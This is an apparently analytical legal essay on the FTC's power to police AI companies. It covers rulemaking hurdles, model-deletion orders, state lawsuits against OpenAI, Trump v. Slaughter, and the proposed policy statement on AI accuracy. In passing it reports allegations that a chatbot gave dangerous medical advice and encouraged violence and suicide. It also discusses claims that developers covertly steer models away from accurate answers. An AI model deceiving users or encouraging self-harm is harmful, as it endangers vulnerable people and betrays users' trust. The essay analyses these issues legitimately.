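A rule would solve much of this problem, because it makes both refunds and penalties available for a first offense. But Section 18 makes rules on unfair or deceptive practices slow to write. Under the U.S. Code, the main steps are:

1. The FTC publishes an advance notice describing the problem, its objectives and possible alternatives, invites responses, and sends the notice to committees in both houses of Congress.
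2. It establishes that it has reason to believe the practice is prevalent, based on earlier orders or other evidence of a widespread pattern.
3. It sends the proposed rule to the same committees 30 days before publishing it.
4. It publishes the exact text with its reasons and takes written comments. For a rule with large economic effects, it must also publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives.
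5. It offers an informal hearing before a presiding officer. If important facts are in dispute, interested parties may be able to cross-examine witnesses.
6. The presiding officer recommends a decision, and the FTC issues the final rule with a statement on how common the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and what the rule will do to the economy.
7. Anyone affected has 60 days to challenge the rule in a federal appeals court, which can strike it down if substantial evidence does not support it or if limits on cross-examination kept important facts hidden.

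Most federal agencies can publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule. Congress has imposed additional steps on the FTC, which take time and each give opponents something to challenge. The FTC tried to speed up rulemaking with its *Revisions to Rules of Practice* (2021), but it could change only its own procedures, not the steps required by law.

The FTC can lose years of work on a rule by skipping one required step, as it did with the click-to-cancel rule. The rule would have required companies to make canceling a subscription as easy as signing up. The FTC began work on it in 2019 and issued the final version in October 2024. It skipped the preliminary economic analysis because it estimated that the rule's annual effect would be below $100 million, the level at which the analysis becomes compulsory. The presiding officer then found that the effect would exceed that amount.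 The FTC published a final analysis but still did not do the preliminary one. In July 2025, days before the rule's main requirements were due to take effect, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the entire rule for that reason, without deciding whether hard-to-cancel subscriptions are unfair.

The FTC did complete two narrower rules. A 2024 rule against impersonating businesses or government agencies took just over two years. It covers, for example, a scammer who uses a cloned voice to pose as a bank. The American Economic Liberties Project's *The FTC Is Holding Corporate Actors Accountable* lists a $20.3 million student-loan scheme as the first case under the rule. A rule against fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, took less than two years and became effective in October 2024. The FTC warned ten companies about possible violations in December 2025, the same month it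 canceled the Rytr order. A business that posts fake reviews written with a tool like Rytr's can therefore face penalties even though the toolmaker no longer does.

The FTC can evidently make a rule under Section 18 in reasonable time if the practice is easy to define and hardly anyone will defend it, as with fake reviews. AI accuracy and safety are harder cases because companies would contest how to measure them, how common the failures are and what compliance would cost.

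The FTC's broadest attempt at a rule began in August 2022 with an advance notice on "commercial surveillance", but the agency never followed it with a proposed rule. The notice included 95 questions about data collection, security and automated decisions, including whether to require companies to show that their systems are accurate. Since then, the closest the FTC has come to an AI rule is a February 2024 proposal to extend the impersonation rule to cover impersonating individuals, which it justified partly by the spread of deepfakes. The proposal would also have covered suppliers who knew or had reason to know that customers would use their products for impersonation, a test close to the one that Ferguson and Meador accepted in Rytr. The FTC does not appear to have adopted it. The agency can issue a policy statement much faster, but violating one does not trigger refunds or penalties.

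### Orders to delete models

Even when the FTC cannot obtain money from a company, it may still be able to make the company delete its models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's 2021 complaint, it led users to believe that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default and could not be turned off. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum used some of their photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses, and that it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and any models and algorithms it had developed with them.

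The FTC has since obtained similar terms from WW (formerly Weight Watchers) over data from children, from the doorbell camera company Ring over customers' videos, and from Rite Aid. All of these companies settled, and no court appears to have decided whether the FTC can impose such a term on a company that contests it.

A company resisting an order to delete its model would rely on *AMG*, in which the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) does not allow disgorgement. Slaughter and others have called model deletion "algorithmic disgorgement", an unfortunate name given that ruling. The company would argue that deleting a finished model punishes past conduct and takes away the profits from it, whereas an injunction is supposed to prevent future harm.

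The FTC would answer that the company exploits people's data every time it runs or sells the model, so deletion stops a continuing wrong. That seems persuasive for a model like Everalbum's, which depended on photos that users had not agreed to share for that purpose. The FTC could also seek deletion through its in-house process, where its orders can go beyond the exact violation if they are reasonably related to it. A deletion order would at least be specific, so it would avoid the vagueness that made the LabMD order unenforceable.

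The argument for deletion is much weaker for a large general-purpose model. If improperly obtained data made up a tiny fraction of the training material, a judge would probably hesitate to order a company to destroy a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that many customers use lawfully. An order to remove the data and retrain the model, or to stop using it for certain purposes, would be easier to defend. Deletion also makes little sense in a case like Workado's, because the company did not build its model by deceiving anyone.

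### Bills in Congress and lawsuits by states

Congress could undo *AMG* with a short statute. Senator Maria Cantwell and five colleagues introduced the *Consumer Protection Remedies Act of 2026* in April. It would let courts order refunds and the surrender of profits under Section 13(b), in both antitrust and consumer cases, and it would cover past conduct. Representative Jan Schakowsky and two other House Democrats introduced a similar bill in July. An earlier version passed the House after the 2021 ruling, according to Schakowsky's office in *Schakowsky, Menendez, Clarke Reintroduce Legislation to Restore FTC Authority* (2026), but it never became law.

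Ferguson has agreed that Congress should act quickly, so the dispute is mostly about how far to go. *Chair Cantwell Introduces S. 4145*, a critique of Cantwell's 2022 bill, objected that it would let the FTC demand ten years of a company's revenue. That concern is fair when a company has made an honest mistake, and a shorter time limit would address it while still allowing customers some refunds. The Senate bill has no Republican sponsors, and both bills will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

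Most states have their own bans on deceptive business practices, and their attorneys general can usually seek both refunds and penalties for a first violation without waiting for Congress to act. The FTC has begun to work with states for this reason. In April 2026, the FTC and Maryland settled a case against Lindsay, a group of car dealerships, over deceptive prices. More than $75 million in charges may be eligible for refunds, and Maryland will administer the refunds and the penalty.

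Eight states used these powers to sue OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate cases, but they coordinated them and share the same lawyers. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the complaints cite dangerous medical advice and encouragement of violence and suicide as evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were unfounded. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite the break-in at Hugging Face as well, and Iowa brought a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Florida sued in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims.

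OpenAI responded that its product has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. States used similar consumer protection claims to win $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), although 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, so the company will find it harder to dismiss the cases as partisan attacks on a Republican administration's AI policy.

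A state can generally recover money only for its own residents, and nine courts may reach different results. But the penalties can be large. Iowa's consumer fraud law allows up to $40,000 per violation, even without an earlier order. If 100 of the 10,000 buyers in the hypothetical lived in Iowa, the state could seek $10,000 in refunds and, if the court counted each sale as a violation, up to $4 million in penalties.

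## Presidential control of the FTC and the proposed statement on AI accuracy

The FTC's commissioners decide which AI companies the agency investigates and sues. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) decision lets the President fire them for any reason, including a disagreement over AI policy. Two days after the June 29 ruling, the FTC published a proposed policy on AI accuracy that President Trump had ordered it to write.

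### The firing of two commissioners

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. He made Andrew Ferguson chairman. Lina Khan, the previous chair, resigned a few weeks later, as outgoing chairs usually do, which left two commissioners from each party. In March, before the Senate had confirmed a replacement, Trump fired both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya.

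The FTC Act allowed a President to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump did not accuse Slaughter or Bedoya of any of these. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution gave him the power to remove them.

Slaughter sued, and a Supreme Court precedent about the FTC supported her. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving any of the reasons the law required. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Court unanimously ruled for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts and so exercised "no part of the executive power". The Court concluded that Congress could therefore limit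 the President's power to remove FTC commissioners.

A federal district judge followed this precedent and ordered the government to let Slaughter do her job. The Supreme Court suspended the order in September 2025 and took the case before the appeals court had decided it. The Court then ruled against Slaughter 6-3, striking down the removal protection and overruling whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

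### The three opinions

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the Supreme Court's majority opinion, began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single President. He reasoned that a President cannot enforce every law personally, so other officials must act for him. If he cannot remove them, he cannot control how they use his power, and voters cannot fairly hold him responsible for the results. Roberts found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress considered who could fire the heads of the new departments. He also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court let a President fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

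Roberts easily applied this to the FTC. The agency enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies for large penalties. He considered all of this executive work and noted that the Court had acknowledged in 1988 that the FTC had some executive power even in 1935. He left open whether the Federal Reserve, and courts outside the regular judiciary such as the Tax Court, could keep their protections.

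Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She wrote that the Constitution does not mention a presidential power to remove officials, and that because Congress creates their offices, it can set reasonable terms for holding them. In her reading, the 1789 debate in Congress was about whether the Senate had to agree to a dismissal and did not settle whether Congress could limit the reasons for one. Congress had been setting up commissions with limits on removal since 1887, more than a dozen Presidents had accepted them, and the Court had upheld the clause it was now striking down.

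Roberts's description of what the FTC does is better than Sotomayor's. Hardly anyone would now defend the Court's 1935 claim that the agency had no executive power, and Sotomayor acknowledged that claim only in a footnote. Roberts's history is more doubtful. Sotomayor quoted the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, whose later work Roberts cites, as concluding that the 1789 decision did not endorse the view that Congress lacked authority to modify the removal power.

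Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the decision's consequences. Congress had given independent agencies the power to write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce laws, perhaps because it assumed that no President would control them. Gorsuch wrote that agencies can still judge disputes in-house, but the President now controls them. He imagined a company that falls out of favor, fends off an investigation by the communications regulator, and then faces an FTC rule against one of its long-standing practices. Congress could try to take the powers back, but it would probably need a two-thirds vote in both houses to overcome a veto.

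Gorsuch wants the courts to respond by limiting how much lawmaking power Congress can give agencies. This could affect the FTC directly, because he cited its power to define "unfair or deceptive" practices as an example of a broad grant with hardly any guidance. If a majority of the justices came to agree with him, the agency, whoever controlled it, might lose much of its authority to write rules for AI.

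### What the ruling means for AI enforcement

The decision did not change what Section 5 prohibits, what the FTC has to prove or how it can recover money. Companies can still fight the agency in court. Commissioners still have seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. But the President does not have to fill the other seats. When the Court ruled, the Commission had two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans.

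The ruling made little immediate difference because the Commission had already followed White House policy when it canceled the Rytr order six months earlier. But future Presidents of either party can now rely on the same power.

There is a good argument for giving an elected President this control over AI policy. How much risk the public should accept from a new technology is largely a political question, and unelected commissioners have no special claim to decide it. Voters who think the Rytr reversal was a mistake can blame the President. Roberts also argued that independent agencies were never free of politics, because an agency that does not depend on the President tends to depend more on Congress.

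The FTC's independence matters more when it chooses whom to investigate. The agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, which also deal with the White House over safety policy. Because the President can now fire the FTC's leaders at will, a commissioner could lose the job for trying to drop a case against a company he dislikes or bring one against a company he favors. Sotomayor warned that agencies like the FTC could be used to punish enemies and reward allies. Outsiders also have less reason to believe that the White House stayed out of a case, even when it did.

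A one-party Commission is also less likely to hear objections from its own members. The two Republican dissents from the Rytr order became the basis for canceling it a year later. The Commission had no Democrat to write a similar dissent when it voted on the AI accuracy proposal.

### The FTC's argument about steering

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to issue a policy statement about state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". Ferguson and Meador approved a proposed version 2-0. The FTC's announcement (2026) openly tied the statement to the president's agenda. In it, Ferguson said public comments would help the agency write a final version that serves Trump's aim of increasing American "global dominance" in AI.

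According to the law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC believes that AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems give the best output the technology allows. As evidence that customers trust these systems, the agency cited one developer's finding that people accept AI output without checking it more than 90 percent of the time. The FTC therefore reasons that a company is probably deceiving users if it deliberately steers its system toward a different goal without telling them. One of its examples is training a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions.

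Under this theory, it does not matter what the company's motive was or whether a state law required the steering. The theory does not cover ordinary errors, or hallucinations. A company can avoid liability by clearly and prominently disclosing that its system puts other goals first, though boilerplate is unlikely to be enough.

The FTC's main example of a state law that causes the problem is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original act banned "algorithmic discrimination", which included AI output that might lead to decisions against people on jobs, loans or health care because of their race. By July 2026, Colorado had repealed those rules, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, and had adopted a revised act, Senate Bill 26-189. The FTC also objects to the revised act, which it reads as requiring companies to avoid output that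 might lead to disparate impacts, meaning worse results for one group even if nobody intended them.

The FTC accepted comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until July 31. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version since.

### Whether users are misled

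The theory fits some cases well. A company that advertised impartial health advice but secretly trained its chatbot to favor one drugmaker's products would be deceiving its users. FDD, a national security think tank, supported the general concern in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). It argued that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people use them for financial, legal and medical help. But FDD thought the proposal was too narrow, since it concentrates on deliberate manipulation and false claims by AI companies.

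In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, endorsed the proposal's points about motive and hallucinations and its view that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is not enough. He mainly objected that the agency had assumed what it needed to prove. Under its own 1983 test for deception, the FTC needs evidence of how consumers understand an implied claim unless the meaning is reasonably clear from the advertisement. The FTC offered no survey and instead inferred a single industry-wide promise from slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket", which Sayyed regards as puffery.

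The 90 percent figure suggests that people rely on AI answers, but it doesn't show what they think the developer trained the system to do. They might expect it to balance accuracy against safety and the law, and the FTC conceded that systems often pursue several goals in ways consumers expect.

The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) found another problem in the FTC's footnotes, which quote xAI describing its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic describing Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". These are different promises, and customers can choose between them. A case based on what one company told its own customers would be much stronger than one based on a presumption about every company.

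The FTC also lacks a clear standard of accuracy. A chatbot can get a date wrong, but a question about whether to end a marriage has no single correct answer. Developers also have no neutral model that they could leave unaltered. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain that a model that has only learned patterns from text is not much use until its developer trains it further, partly on people's judgments about which answers are better. Sayyed would limit the FTC's theory to things the agency can check, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to use.

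Reducing bias does not necessarily reduce accuracy, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. If a face recognition system misidentifies one group more often than others, reducing the errors for that group makes the system more accurate. The FTC's concern is more plausible for a tool that predicts loan defaults, because adjusting its scores to equalize approval rates could make the predictions less accurate. But the customer is usually a lender, which may have to obey the same antidiscrimination law and may well want a product that helps it do so.

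The agency's evidence that companies secretly distort facts is also thin. According to Sayyed, it rests on one news story about remarks by an Anthropic employee. Sayyed suggested that the FTC use its power to order companies to report what they promise and how they train their systems. That seems like the right place to begin, especially because the FTC punishes advertisers for making claims without evidence.

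### Whether the First Amendment protects output

Fraud is one of the few kinds of speech that the government can punish because of its content, so the FTC can sue a company that lies about how its chatbot works. The agency would have much more trouble justifying a case about the views expressed in the chatbot's answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to display as expression, and said it was not the government's job to "un-bias" private speech.

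Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that developers make similar choices when they train a model. They ask readers to imagine an agency using newspapers' promises of truth as grounds to make them either change their editing or carry a prominent warning about their ideology. They also note that a later Commission could use the same theory against a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccines.

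The newspaper comparison fits a chatbot that discusses history better than it fits a program that scores job applicants. *Moody* did not settle how the First Amendment applies to AI training, and Sayyed notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett described a related question about large language models as open.

The FTC made its position harder to defend by choosing ideological examples from only one side of politics, such as "equity" and "left-wing ideology". A footnote exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. Sayyed objects that an undisclosed safety rule also steers users away from what they asked for. The FTC could reply, probably correctly, that most people expect a chatbot to refuse to help a hacker, but it would need evidence to distinguish safety steering from ideological steering. Otherwise a court could conclude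 that the FTC is singling out a political viewpoint, which the First Amendment rarely permits.

The offer to let companies disclose their goals does not fully solve this. The government can generally make businesses disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A notice that a hiring tool follows Colorado's antidiscrimination law would probably qualify, but a notice that the tool puts ideology ahead of accuracy would not, because the company might sincerely disagree. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest instead requiring developers to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user types anything. These already exist, so publishing them would not force a company to adopt the government's opinion of its values.

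### Whether the FTC can override state law

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law even when Congress has not expressly said so. This happens if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC Act has no express preemption clause, so the agency relies on such a conflict, arguing that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

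That would be true of such a law, but the FTC has not shown that Colorado has one. As Sayyed points out, a company could adjust its system to satisfy Colorado and tell customers that it had done so. The FTC's proposal treats adequate disclosure as a cure for deception, so by the FTC's own reasoning the company can obey both laws. Steptoe also identifies disclosure as a way to comply with both. The FTC might answer that prominent warnings would drive customers away, but that burden would not make Colorado's law conflict with a ban on deception.

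Another obstacle is that the document is a policy statement, in which an agency explains how it intends to apply the law. A policy statement does not bind companies or courts, and taking public comments does not turn it into a rule. The FTC can displace some state laws through rulemaking. In *American Financial Services Association v. FTC* (1985), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an FTC rule prohibiting debt collection remedies that state law allowed. To do the same for AI, the agency would have to complete the slow Section 18 process and assemble the evidence that its proposal lacks.

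Courts are also now less likely to accept the FTC's interpretation of Section 5. For forty years, they generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still consider an agency's view if its reasoning is persuasive. They therefore don't have to accept the President's reading of Section 5, even though he can now dismiss commissioners who refuse to adopt it.

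The FTC could more easily defend a narrower claim. Sayyed recommends that it delete the preemption argument and say only that following state law is no defense to deception. In *Spiegel v. FTC* (1976), the federal appeals court in Chicago similarly held that conduct could violate Section 5 even if state law allowed it. Under the narrower claim, Colorado's act would remain in force, but a company that followed it while advertising that only accuracy shaped its output could still face an FTC case.

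Even a non-binding statement could change what companies do. Steptoe already advises businesses to consider whether complying with state AI laws affects what their users expect. A company that wants to avoid an FTC investigation might add warnings, or lobby Colorado to weaken its law, without testing the theory in court. Congress could settle the matter by passing a preemption statute, and Trump's order also told two White House advisers to draft a proposal for one.
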